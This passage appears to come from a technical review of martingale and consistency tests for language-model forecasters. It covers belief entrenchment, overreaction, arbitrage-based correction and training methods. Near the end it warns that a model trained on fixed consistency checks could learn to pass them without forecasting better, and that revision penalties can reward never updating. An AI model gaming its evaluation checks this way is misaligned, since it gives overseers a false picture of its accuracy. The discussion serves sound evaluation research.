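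The excess-movement test can miss errors that a simple test for average drift detects more often. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, then updated correctly. With 100 paths, the excess-movement test rejected only 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate, while the drift test rejected 52% of the time.

A forecaster can overreact to evidence and still be coherent. If signals are right 75% of the time, each one should multiply the odds by 3. A forecaster who believes the signals are right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, giving each signal about 126% of its proper weight. In the simulations described above, this forecaster would show more than 20% excess movement, even if their beliefs were coherent. But a coherent forecaster who was unsure how reliable the signals were would learn from the outcomes,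 so an excess that persists after many resolved questions is harder to explain this way.

Testing market prices requires the further assumption that a price equals somebody's probability. For example, traders may pay extra for a contract that pays out in bad times, and its price can then violate the movement identity even if every trader is coherent.

We can test coherence alone by asking forecasters to predict their own next forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 40% probability today but expects to give it 50% on average next week is incoherent, whatever the world is like. Ordinary forecast logs rarely contain such predictions, so rejecting the martingale hypothesis usually leaves both explanations open.

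## How language models perform on these tests

Most martingale tests of language models define a step as something other than a period of time, such as a paragraph of reasoning, a batch of experimental results or one more answer to the same question. The choice of step matters because models entrenched their beliefs in one of these settings and overreacted in another.

### Opinions within a chain of reasoning

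*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's opinion changes while it reasons. The researchers tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their opinions) and from decisions to accept or reject papers at a machine-learning conference. The models reasoned step by step (chain of thought). Another language model, normally GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave a probability for each step, and the researchers calculated the martingale score from these probabilities.

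No new evidence arrived during the reasoning. A coherent reasoner may still change its mind, since working through an argument can reveal something it had missed, but the average direction of the change should not be predictable from its initial opinion.

He and colleagues tested six models on each type of question with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model), with one telling the model to be critical of its own opinion, and with one telling it to argue only for what it already believed. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought settings, averaging 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView.

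| System prompt | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Be critical of your opinion | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your opinion | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

The prompts affected scores on forecasting questions as one would expect if the scores measured entrenchment, but they did not do so on paper reviews. All three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their own opinion about a paper, and two of the three were statistically significant. The published average for paper reviews, 0.086, matches the average of the scores' absolute values. The average of the signed scores is 0.057.

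These scores describe a single step. If the average belief is 50% and the score is 0.037, a belief of 70% rises by about 0.7 points in one step and reaches about 75% after six, a modest drift for a forecast. On r/ChangeMyView, a belief of 70% would reach about 86% after six steps.

Settings with martingale scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasting, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast when the martingale score was zero, and worse when the martingale score was 0.04. The association remained when He and colleagues controlled for the model, prompt, type of question and method of reasoning, although they could not establish it for paper reviews alone.

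Entrenchment of this size should by itself reduce accuracy only slightly. If the right forecast is 70%, forecasting 75% instead increases the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.2125. Any larger difference between settings would need another cause, such as a model that reasons badly and is also overconfident.

He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate a question from opposite sides. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none was statistically significant. They conclude from their pooled analysis that debate reduces entrenchment, but on paper reviews the debate scores averaged 0.14, higher than for chain of thought.

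DeepSeek R1 showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models. It was also the only one of the six trained specifically to reason, using reinforcement learning. Developers now train most leading models this way, so the averages for the other five may be poor evidence of how current systems perform.

### Opinions as experimental results arrive

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, published in September 2026, tested what happens when models do receive new evidence. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) searched for the best combination of ingredients or building blocks, for example the ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. Each search lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model chose a small batch of experiments, and the researchers looked up the results in an existing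 data set instead of running the experiments. Each prompt contained all the results so far.

A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the model's reasoning in each round and estimated the probability the model gave to each option being in the best combination. For example, the judge might assign 45% to one concentration and divide the rest among the others. The best combination is fixed throughout a campaign, so these probabilities should form a martingale. The analysis covered about 670,000 probabilities from 1,350 campaigns on six data sets.

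At every step, the martingale score was negative and movement exceeded uncertainty reduction, even after correcting for random measurement error. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of data as after later ones. Their initial beliefs seem to have lost much of their influence after only a few data points.

The models may have been coherent but started with mistaken ideas about chemistry. Each data set has only one true answer, and a model could repeat the same mistake in every campaign it ran on that data set. To vary what the models knew, the biochemical study replaced chemical names with generic labels in one condition. In another, it disguised the problem as a choice among unrelated things such as cars, animals and trees. The models overreacted to a similar degree in all conditions, so mistaken ideas about chemistry are unlikely to fully explain the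 overreaction.

The judge is a more serious concern. Its probabilities were badly overconfident when checked against which options actually performed well, and the study could not establish whether the judge or the models caused this. If the judge turned every mild preference into a strong one, the recorded beliefs would swing too far whenever the preference changed. The noise correction would not remove this error, because it assumes that errors average zero and are independent between rounds.

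As a check, the researchers estimated beliefs from the experiments the models chose, without using the judge. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with the judge's and also showed overreaction. Choices are an imperfect record of belief, however, because a good experimenter sometimes tests an option because it is uncertain. The models did little of this. An intention to explore appeared in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they mostly chose combinations close to those already in the prompt.

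The researchers call this habit context-stickiness. When they removed the list of past results from the prompt and let the model learn from the data only through a statistical tool, its choices became much more exploratory. They suggest that this dependence on data in the prompt also causes the overreaction. They did not report whether removing the list also brought the martingale score closer to zero, which would have tested the suggestion directly.

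### Entrenchment or overreaction?

Random error in the judge's probabilities cannot by itself explain why the two studies disagree. Independent errors lower the martingale score. He and colleagues did not correct for them, so if their judge's errors were independent, the true scores would be higher than the published ones.

But the errors in the judge's probabilities may not have been independent. In the published prompt, the judge receives the entire chain of reasoning and gives all the probabilities in a single response. It is supposed to base each probability only on the steps up to that point, but it has already seen how the argument ends. If that knowledge affects the early probabilities, they will be slightly too high before a rise and slightly too low before a fall, which makes the score positive.

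For example, suppose a model's true beliefs are a martingale, vary across questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and change at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the judge shifts every earlier belief a tenth of the way towards the final one, the measured score is about 0.014 instead of zero. If it shifts them a fifth of the way, the score is about 0.025, two thirds of the average for forecasting. Under these assumptions, no shift of this kind could raise the score above 0.04, so only much larger changes in belief, or real entrenchment, could explain the average of 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView.

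Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Other language models and two human raters broadly agreed with the judge, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But the human raters did the same task, so they could have made the same mistake. A better check would show the judge one step at a time and ask for a probability before revealing the next. The biochemical study came closer, because its judge read each round separately and could not see later results.

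A further difficulty is that He and colleagues asked the judge for its own assessment as an independent observer, so their score measures how a reader's opinion changes while reading the model's argument. If a model settles on an answer immediately and then defends it for six paragraphs, the reader may become steadily more convinced even though the model's own probability never changes. This is a problem for users, but it is different from entrenchment in the model.

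Systems that state a probability as they go could remove the need for the judge. Murphy's forecasting agent states one after every search. Murphy warns that these probabilities may not be consistent with proper Bayesian inference, because a language model chooses each one instead of calculating it from the previous one.

The two results do not necessarily conflict. The models in one study had only their own arguments to respond to, while those in the other received new, noisy data in every round. The card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues showed that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and the biochemical study cites work in which language models also overreacted to weak evidence.

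The same fault can also produce a martingale score of either sign, depending on which two probabilities are compared. Suppose a model starts at 60%, which is correct, and raises its forecast to 70% while reasoning. Comparing the forecasts before and after reasoning shows entrenchment. But events of this kind happen only 60% of the time, so the average revision from 70% to the outcome is a fall of ten points, which looks like overreaction if only the final forecasts and outcomes are recorded. A martingale score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happened between the two probabilities.

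### Repeated answers to the same question

A model can also generate its own sequence of evidence. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and we draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red is initially 1/2. It becomes 2/3 after a red ball and 1/3 after a blue one. These average to 1/2, so the first draw changes the probability, but not in a predictable direction.

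A language model that repeatedly answers a question while seeing its earlier answers resembles such an urn. If it treats each answer as a draw from one unknown distribution, as a Bayesian statistician would, its probabilities for the next answer must form a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this in 2024 on artificial tasks involving simple random variables, such as coin tosses. They found violations and concluded that language models do not in general learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way.

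In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question up to 100 times in a row. Before each answer, they read the probability of every option directly from the model, so no judge could introduce errors.

The average probabilities drifted at first. In Kim and colleagues' main example, a common-sense question put to the Llama model, the drift lasted for about five answers and then largely stopped. They point out that stable averages do not prove that the probabilities had become a martingale, because rises after some sequences of answers could cancel falls after others. They therefore also compared the model's prediction for the next answer with its prediction for later answers, given the same history. The gap between these predictions shrank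 too as the sequence grew.

Placing "seed answers" at the start of the sequence reduced the early drift. These are answers the model gives when it is asked the question in the usual way, several times and independently. Five seed answers give the model a rough summary of its own uncertainty, which it would otherwise need several steps to build up.

Another remedy was to train the model to drift less. The researchers generated many continuations of a sequence and compared the model's average prediction for an early answer with its average prediction for a later one, up to six steps ahead. They then used a penalty for the gap, which they call a self-consistency loss, to bring the early prediction closer to the later one, which they held fixed as the target. If the model gave option A an average of 60% on the first answer and 45% on the sixth, training would pull the 60% down towards 45%. They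 trained only on common-sense questions, but the drift also fell on two other sets of questions.

The table shows the percentage of questions that the Llama model answered correctly.

| Method | Common sense | School science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in the usual way | 78.0 | 80.5 | 61.2 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0 | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0 | 80.7 | 61.2 |
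| After training, five seeds | 77.0 | 80.5 | 62.2 |

Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it fails to reach immediately. The second row is evidence against this. Without seed answers, the probabilities settled over long sequences, but the resulting answers were much worse than those from asking once. Seed answers restored the accuracy, probably because they kept the sequence close to the model's usual answers.

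Calibration improved in some cases. Compared with asking in the usual way, training and five seed answers reduced the average gap between the Llama model's confidence and its accuracy from 25 to 16 percentage points on general knowledge, from 13 to 8 on school science and from 11 to 7 on common sense. The OLMo model's gap also fell, though only slightly on school science, and its Brier score got slightly worse on two of the three sets. Such mixed results are not surprising, because consistency does not guarantee calibration.

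This experiment also provides little evidence about how models respond to news, because the model's instructions were to draw each answer independently and ignore its previous ones. A model that followed these instructions exactly would never change its probabilities, so it would pass the test without updating on anything.

### Real questions asked again later

The most relevant test for forecasting is to ask a model the same dated question again after more news has arrived. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, did this with yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They asked each question as of the day it opened, and again as of the day of a later news story, with the story's headline in the prompt. For 1,613 question-and-story pairs, they compared the change in the model's answer with the change in the website's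 combined human forecast over the same period.

The models often moved in the right direction but by much less than the human forecasters. The comparison is biased towards showing underreaction, because the human forecast could reflect everything that happened between the two dates, while the model received one headline. A coherent model with less information should move less. Yuan and colleagues also chose dates on which forecasters had posted comments, and people are more likely to comment when something important has happened. The models were also very small by current standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and gave their probabilities on a coarse scale from 1 to 10.

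In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark they built from events on the prediction market Kalshi. The models make a new forecast each time half of the remaining time has passed, so for an event that closes in 16 days, they would forecast 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before the close. Each time, every model receives the same freshly retrieved news and current market prices. The results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport.

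Forecasts generally became more accurate as the events approached. Several models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was far off, but worse scores near the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that traders absorb late news faster than the models do. They excluded forecasts made in the last three hours, when access to live information matters more than judgement. On the remaining forecasts, GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. The other four models they highlight scored between 0.189 and 0.219.

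The martingale condition links these accuracy figures to the size of forecast revisions. If a coherent forecaster's Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.15 between two dates, the mean squared revision must be 0.05, which corresponds to a typical revision of about 22 percentage points. Larger revisions would suggest that the model changed its forecasts more than its gain in accuracy justified. The comparison must use the same events on both dates, but a chart of accuracy by lead time may include some events only at the shorter lead times.

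A martingale test could also miss the caution in the Prophet Arena forecasts. When the market price implied that an event was almost certain, many models gave it a noticeably lower probability, even though they could see the price. Suppose that the market price is a martingale and that a model's forecast is always three quarters of the way from 50% to the price, so it reports 80% when the market is at 90%. The model's forecasts are then a martingale too, and the fault is visible only in the outcomes, when events it put at 80% happen 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues showed this caution for events that happened, where a lower probability is always worse, so their chart alone cannot establish that the models were too cautious overall.

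Every forecast in Prophet Arena uses the current market price, so the forecast paths would also be hard to use as a test of the models themselves. A model that copied the price would reproduce the market's revisions, whether good or bad. A better experiment would withhold prices, keep earlier evidence available and run each model several times on every date to measure the noise in its forecasts.

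*TimeSeek* (2026) is about the reliability of forecasting agents over time. But no published study appears to report martingale scores, or movement compared with uncertainty reduction, for current leading models that answered the same real-world questions repeatedly as news arrived. It is therefore still unknown whether their forecasts show entrenchment, overreaction or neither.

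## Using the martingale condition to correct or train a forecaster

We can impose the martingale condition before any outcome is known by asking a forecaster about possible news instead of waiting for it. Let A be the signing of a peace treaty this year, and B a meeting between the two presidents next month. By the end of next month, everyone will know whether they met. If they did, a coherent forecaster's probability for the treaty will on average be P(A given B), and otherwise P(A given not B). Today's forecast must equal the average of the two, weighted by the chance of each:

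P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A given not B).

Four questions asked on the same day are enough to check one step of the martingale condition. Suppose a model gives a treaty a 50% chance and a meeting between the presidents a 50% chance. It puts the treaty at 80% if the presidents meet and 40% if they don't. The weighted average of these two conditional forecasts is 60%, so the model's own probabilities imply that its forecast will rise by ten points on average once the meeting has either happened or not. The martingale condition requires an expected change of zero, so the forecast should already be 60%.

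The check covers only the revisions a model predicts it will make. A model could give four consistent answers today and still jump to 95% when the presidents meet, and only a forecast path would show that jump.

### The size of a violation

A trader can profit from these four answers if the model will trade at its own probabilities. The trader buys a treaty ticket for 50 cents and sells two others, one for 80 cents that counts only if the presidents meet and one for 40 cents that counts only if they don't. The trader refunds the price of whichever one doesn't count. The trader also sells 0.4 of a ticket on the meeting for 20 cents. The table gives the profit in cents.

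| Trades | Presidents meet | They don't meet |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty ticket bought, conditional ticket sold | 30 | −10 |
| 0.4 of a ticket on the meeting, sold | −20 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The fate of the treaty doesn't matter, because the trader has bought one ticket on it and sold another.

If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever, and every violation would be worth an unlimited amount. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore let the prices respond to trading. A trader who moves a probability from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. If a model gives two different probabilities, p and m, to the same event, this profit is

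−2 log( √(pm) + √((1 − p)(1 − m)) ).

Paleka and colleagues calculated the profit on the four-question check numerically, but the same formula works if p is the direct forecast of A and m is the weighted average. In the example, p is 50% and m is 60%, so the trader earns a profit of 0.010 by moving all four prices.

| Question | Model's answer | Price after trading |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 50% | 55% |
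| Meeting | 50% | 48% |
| Treaty, if they meet | 80% | 77% |
| Treaty, if they don't meet | 40% | 35% |

The new prices are consistent. Even the chance of a meeting has changed, although nothing suggests the model was wrong about it. The calculation spreads the correction over all the answers because any of them could have caused the inconsistency.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, so this example narrowly fails. The same ten-point gap gives a larger profit near 0% or 100%. For example, probabilities of 1% and 11% for the same event give a profit of 0.057.

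### Which checks tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini. Most models answered 500 sets of related questions for each check. The researchers compared each model's average violation with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. One group of questions came from forecasting websites, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

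| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) lies within its possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The four-question martingale step | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The martingale step was among the worst predictors of accuracy. It did better on the website questions under a second measure of inconsistency, which allows for the random error of a forecaster who estimates each probability by counting simulated outcomes. Under this measure, the correlation was 0.77 on the website questions but only 0.06 on the news questions. These comparisons included at most 14 forecasters, so the smaller correlations could easily be due to chance. Even the larger ones partly reflect the tendency of better models to do better at everything. For example, errors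 on a general-knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38.

The first check in the table may work better because it detects models that cautiously give answers too close to 50%, which is a common fault. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the four-question check, since any weighted average of 50% and 50% is 50%. It fails the first check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. The profit is 0.069, almost seven times the threshold. Models that give answers too close to 50% also tend to have poor Brier scores, so both measures penalise the same fault.

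### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

Since the trader's final prices are consistent, they could serve as corrected forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to try this. For each question, it generates related questions, asks a language model for all the probabilities, calculates the trader's final prices and returns the price for the original question.

The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The system combines the first two answers for the original question and returns about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it combines the last two answers and returns about 65%.

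Paleka and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini and repeated the correction up to four times. With the four-question check, they chose a new event B each time. The table shows the results on news questions after four corrections.

| Check used for the correction | Average violation of that check | Violation of P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.185 |
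| Negation | from 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | from 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Four-question step | from 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the check it targeted. But making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% doubled the violations of another check and made the forecasts less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or fix inconsistencies it doesn't target.

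The martingale step gave the best Brier score in the table, but much of the gain may come from averaging out random errors. The paraphrase correction, which only averages answers to differently worded versions of one question, did almost as well. The four-question step was also the hardest to repair. Before correction, 27% of the test cases failed it, and after four corrections 20% still did.

### Asking a model to predict its next forecast

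A more direct approach, mentioned earlier, is to ask a model to predict its own next forecast. The prediction should equal today's forecast. This does not require choosing an event B, but the model can meet the condition without any reasoning by repeating the number it has just given.

Rewards could make the model take the prediction seriously. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests rewarding each forecast for being close to the model's next forecast. If the penalty is the squared difference, the best forecast is the expected value of the next one. The last forecast in the chain should match the true probability, so the one before it should too, and so on back to the first. A model has no reason to imitate a mistake it expects to make later, because the later forecast would also earn a higher reward by avoiding the mistake. The proposal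 also suggests explaining this argument to the model.

The argument assumes that the model's forecasts depend only on the reward. If an optimistic bias also puts each forecast two points above the expected next one, the first of ten forecasts will be 20 points too high. Each revision would lower the forecast by only two points on average, which is hard to notice in noisy data. Redwood Research expects training with these rewards to correct the bias quickly, since every step penalises it. A model that is told about the rewards but not trained on them would not get this correction.

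### Temporal-difference learning

Redwood Research compares its proposal to temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988. This method trains earlier predictions towards later ones. For a single event, the rule is

pₜ ← pₜ + α (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ),

where α is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. At the last step, the outcome, 1 or 0, takes the place of pₜ₊₁. The expression in brackets is the revision. If revisions from some situation are upward on average, the rule raises the forecast made in that situation, and it stops changing the forecast on average once the revisions average zero. The resting point of the rule is therefore a martingale.

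The alternative to training on later forecasts is to wait for the outcome and train every earlier forecast on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that outcomes are correct on average but very noisy, while later forecasts are less noisy but may be wrong, in which case training passes their errors back to the earlier forecasts.

Sutton's demonstration used a random walk. A token starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. The task is to predict, from each square, whether it will leave on the right. The correct probabilities are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, and each is the average of its neighbours, counting a left exit as 0 and a right exit as 1. From the middle square, the final outcome is 0 or 1, with a variance of 1/4. The correct forecast one move later is 1/3 or 2/3, with a variance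 of 1/36, so as a training target it has one ninth of the variance. In Sutton's experiment, temporal-difference learning converged faster than learning from outcomes.

The bias is clearest at the start. If every square begins with a forecast of 50%, the first move from the middle doesn't change the middle square's forecast, because the next square's forecast is also 50%. At first, only the outer squares' forecasts change, when tokens leave the row, and later updates spread this information inwards. Without outcomes at the ends, all five forecasts would stay at 50%.

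The reduction in noise could be larger for forecasts of real events. In the earlier rain example, a television bulletin moves a forecast from 50% to 60% or 40%. The variance of Friday's outcome is 0.25 and the variance of Tuesday's forecast is 0.01, so the noise falls by a factor of 25. The factor would be larger for questions on which little news arrives each week.

Temporal-difference learning requires the later forecast to use all the information behind the earlier one. The forgetful weather forecaster gives a well-founded 60% or 40% on Monday, then 50% every Tuesday. Training Monday's forecasts towards Tuesday's would turn them into 50% as well, which would make the martingale score perfect but worsen the Brier score. A forecasting system that starts a new search each week could get worse in the same way, so it would have to keep its earlier evidence during training.

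### Related methods for training forecasters

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model's forecasts of real events towards its own later forecasts of the same events. The closest examples use either a different task or a different training target.

UiPath's *Learning to classify sequences one token at a time* describes training models to classify a text before they have read all of it, using a temporal-consistency method that links the predictions made as the text gets longer. The paper reports that, on medical abstracts in 23 classes, the method improved results about as much as making the model roughly ten times larger, and helped most when the model had read only a few words. The information set grows here because each prediction can use every word that the previous one used, as well as the new ones. Kim and colleagues applied a similar loss to repeated answers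 to one question, where no new information arrives from outside.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) trains on prices from the prediction market Polymarket instead of noisy outcomes. Like a later forecast, a price is much less noisy than the outcome, but it comes from other people on the same day, so this is not temporal-difference learning. Levy trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 512 binary questions with the most trading. The model came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but this comparison measures agreement with the market, which was also the training target.

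Levy also tested how much noisy outcomes slow learning. In one experiment, the model trained on arithmetic problems whose correct answers lay between 25 and 75. In the noisy version, an answer of 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise, just as an event with a 60% chance either happens or doesn't. One noisy run learned almost as well as with the correct answers. Another did little better than a run rewarded only for using the right format. The two noisy runs differed only in their random draws, which matter a great deal when there are only a few hundred training questions.

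Other developers accept the noise and use more questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models on the outcomes of resolved events and reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration. *OracleProto* (2026) lists several such systems. It also lists Echo, whose developers reward the forecasting process on events that have not yet resolved.

### Does enforcing consistency improve accuracy?

Mathematics gives a reason to expect some benefit from making forecasts consistent. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Winning by at least five implies winning by at least one, so these probabilities can't both be right. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts is called projection, and for constraints like this one it never increases the total squared distance from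 the true probabilities. Foster and Stine's martingale filter relies on the same fact.

The guarantee covers only the total squared error. If the true probabilities in this example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) were 40% and 30%, projection would reduce that total from 0.04 to 0.025. But it would also move the first forecast away from the correct value, so someone who cares only about that question would be worse off.

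Yuan, Alur and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind each forecast can help decide which one to change. They started with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. For each question, another model wrote several related questions, such as ones about the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, or a series of increasingly broad events. GPT-5.1 forecast these too. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning, and revised the probabilities. Its training combined three penalties, weighted about equally: the Brier score on resolved questions, the remaining inconsistency, and the squared distance from the original forecasts.

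The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions published after the smaller model's release. The table compares the full method with several alternatives. The last column covers forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs on the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
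| Simple average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every inconsistency were much less accurate than the full method, and one was less accurate than the original forecasts. In that test, GPT-5.1 received only the questions, the original probabilities and the constraints, so it had to change the probabilities without the evidence behind them. When it received the reasoning but no explicit constraints, its Brier score improved by 5.8%, although inconsistency fell by only 18%.

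Only the full method achieved large gains in both accuracy and consistency. The accuracy gains came from training on outcomes with access to the reasoning. Removing the penalty for inconsistency made the Brier score slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs also made no significant difference to accuracy. The added consistency did not reduce accuracy, and it is useful to anyone who needs the forecasts to fit together.

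FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports a closer link between the two. The company compared nine versions of its forecasting agents on 1,430 resolved questions. A language model reviewed each agent's forecasts for conflicts, including ones that break no law of probability. For instance, an agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. Together, these forecasts imply a 7-in-8 chance that Austria would be invaded if any such country were. The model adjusted the forecasts to remove the conflicts, and FutureSearch measured inconsistency by the size of the adjustments.

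The most accurate agent, based on Claude Opus 5, needed an average change of 0.96 percentage points per question, while the least accurate, based on Claude Sonnet 5, needed 2.04. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier score. The repairs improved every agent's Brier score, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, but only four of the improvements were significant.

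This is a company's report on its own system, and nine agents is a small sample, especially since several share the same underlying model. The reviewer also uses its own knowledge of the world. If it moves a forecast of an Austrian invasion from 7% to almost zero, it is correcting a bad forecast as well as an inconsistency. The size of the repairs may therefore partly measure how far an agent's forecasts are from those of a capable reviewer, which would be related to accuracy even if the agent's forecasts were consistent with each other. One could test this by having the same model review each forecast on its own and checking whether its changes predict accuracy equally well.

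Both studies concern consistency between related questions rather than between successive forecasts on one question. An agent could give two rival candidates 80% and 20% on Monday, 20% and 80% on Tuesday, and 80% and 20% again on Wednesday, and still be consistent on each day. The results are encouraging for consistency in general, but they don't show that enforcing the martingale condition over time would improve accuracy.

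### The forecaster that never moves

A forecaster can satisfy the martingale condition by never revising its first forecasts. Its martingale score is then zero, and its movement equals its uncertainty reduction because both are zero. Including the outcomes as final revisions may not reveal the problem either, because if the first forecasts were calibrated, the jumps to 0% or 100% also average zero.

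A training penalty on revisions rewards this behaviour. Consider the television bulletin again. The right forecast on Tuesday is 60% or 40%, but suppose the model moves by only x from Monday's 50%. Its expected Brier score on Tuesday is 0.24 + (0.1 − x)². If we add a penalty of λx² for the revision, the total is lowest when

x = 0.1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model learns to move to 55% or 45%, half as far as it should. With a very large λ, it learns to stay at 50%. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos found that small language models moved too little in response to news, and a penalty of this kind would make them move even less.

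Two changes make the penalty less harmful. One is to adjust only the earlier forecast and hold the later one fixed, as temporal-difference learning does. Adjusting both would also pull Tuesday's forecast back towards Monday's. The other is to penalise the average revision over many possible pieces of news, instead of each revision separately. A coherent forecaster that moves to 60% or 40% then incurs no penalty. The forecaster that never moves also incurs none, so these changes stop the penalty from favouring it but give no incentive to improve on it.

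### Scores that reward useful movement

An accuracy score supplies that reason. Yang and colleagues recall a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared difference between each forecast and how often the events assigned that forecast happen. Resolution is the variance of those frequencies, so it is high when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty here depends only on how common the events are, and equals 0.25 if half of them happen. The table applies the formula to three ways of revising Monday's 50% after the bulletin.

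| Tuesday's forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 55% or 45% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.2425 |
| 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

All three satisfy the martingale condition between Monday and Tuesday, so only the Brier score separates them. The reward should depend on accuracy, not on the spread of the forecasts, because a model could increase the spread by adding random errors.

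Measuring resolution requires outcomes. Before they arrive, a trainer can use a substitute, such as the distance from a market price, as Levy did. If the market moves to 60% or 40% after the bulletin, a forecast that stays at 50% has a mean squared distance of 0.01 from the price. Yuan, Alur and colleagues penalise the distance from the original forecasts, which discourages the model from becoming consistent by moving every forecast to 50%. If the original forecasts were 20% and 80%, moving both to 50% would add 0.09 to the penalty. Both substitutes depend on how good the market prices or original forecasts are.

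Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on a fixed set of consistency checks might learn to pass them without forecasting any better. They suggest choosing checks at random, or having a second model search for checks that the first will fail. This would catch a model that answers 50% to everything, including the chance that two events both happen, but not one that treats every event as an independent fair coin toss and gives 25% to each pair. The coin-toss forecasts come from a valid probability model, so they pass every possible check, although they contain no information about the world.

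## Where open-ended forecasting differs from an option market

Option pricing theory relies on conditions that option markets roughly meet but open-ended forecasting often does not. Better experiments can remove some of these differences.

| In an option market | What better experiments can do for forecasts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Traders profit from inconsistent prices | Let a simulated trader bet against the forecaster | Nobody has to correct the forecasts |
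| Discounted prices are a martingale | Adjust market prices or leave them out | The right adjustment is uncertain for distant events |
| Information accumulates | Keep the same model and save its evidence | Developers replace the models that people use |
| The contract covers every outcome | Ask clearly worded yes-or-no questions | Some possibilities occur to nobody in advance |
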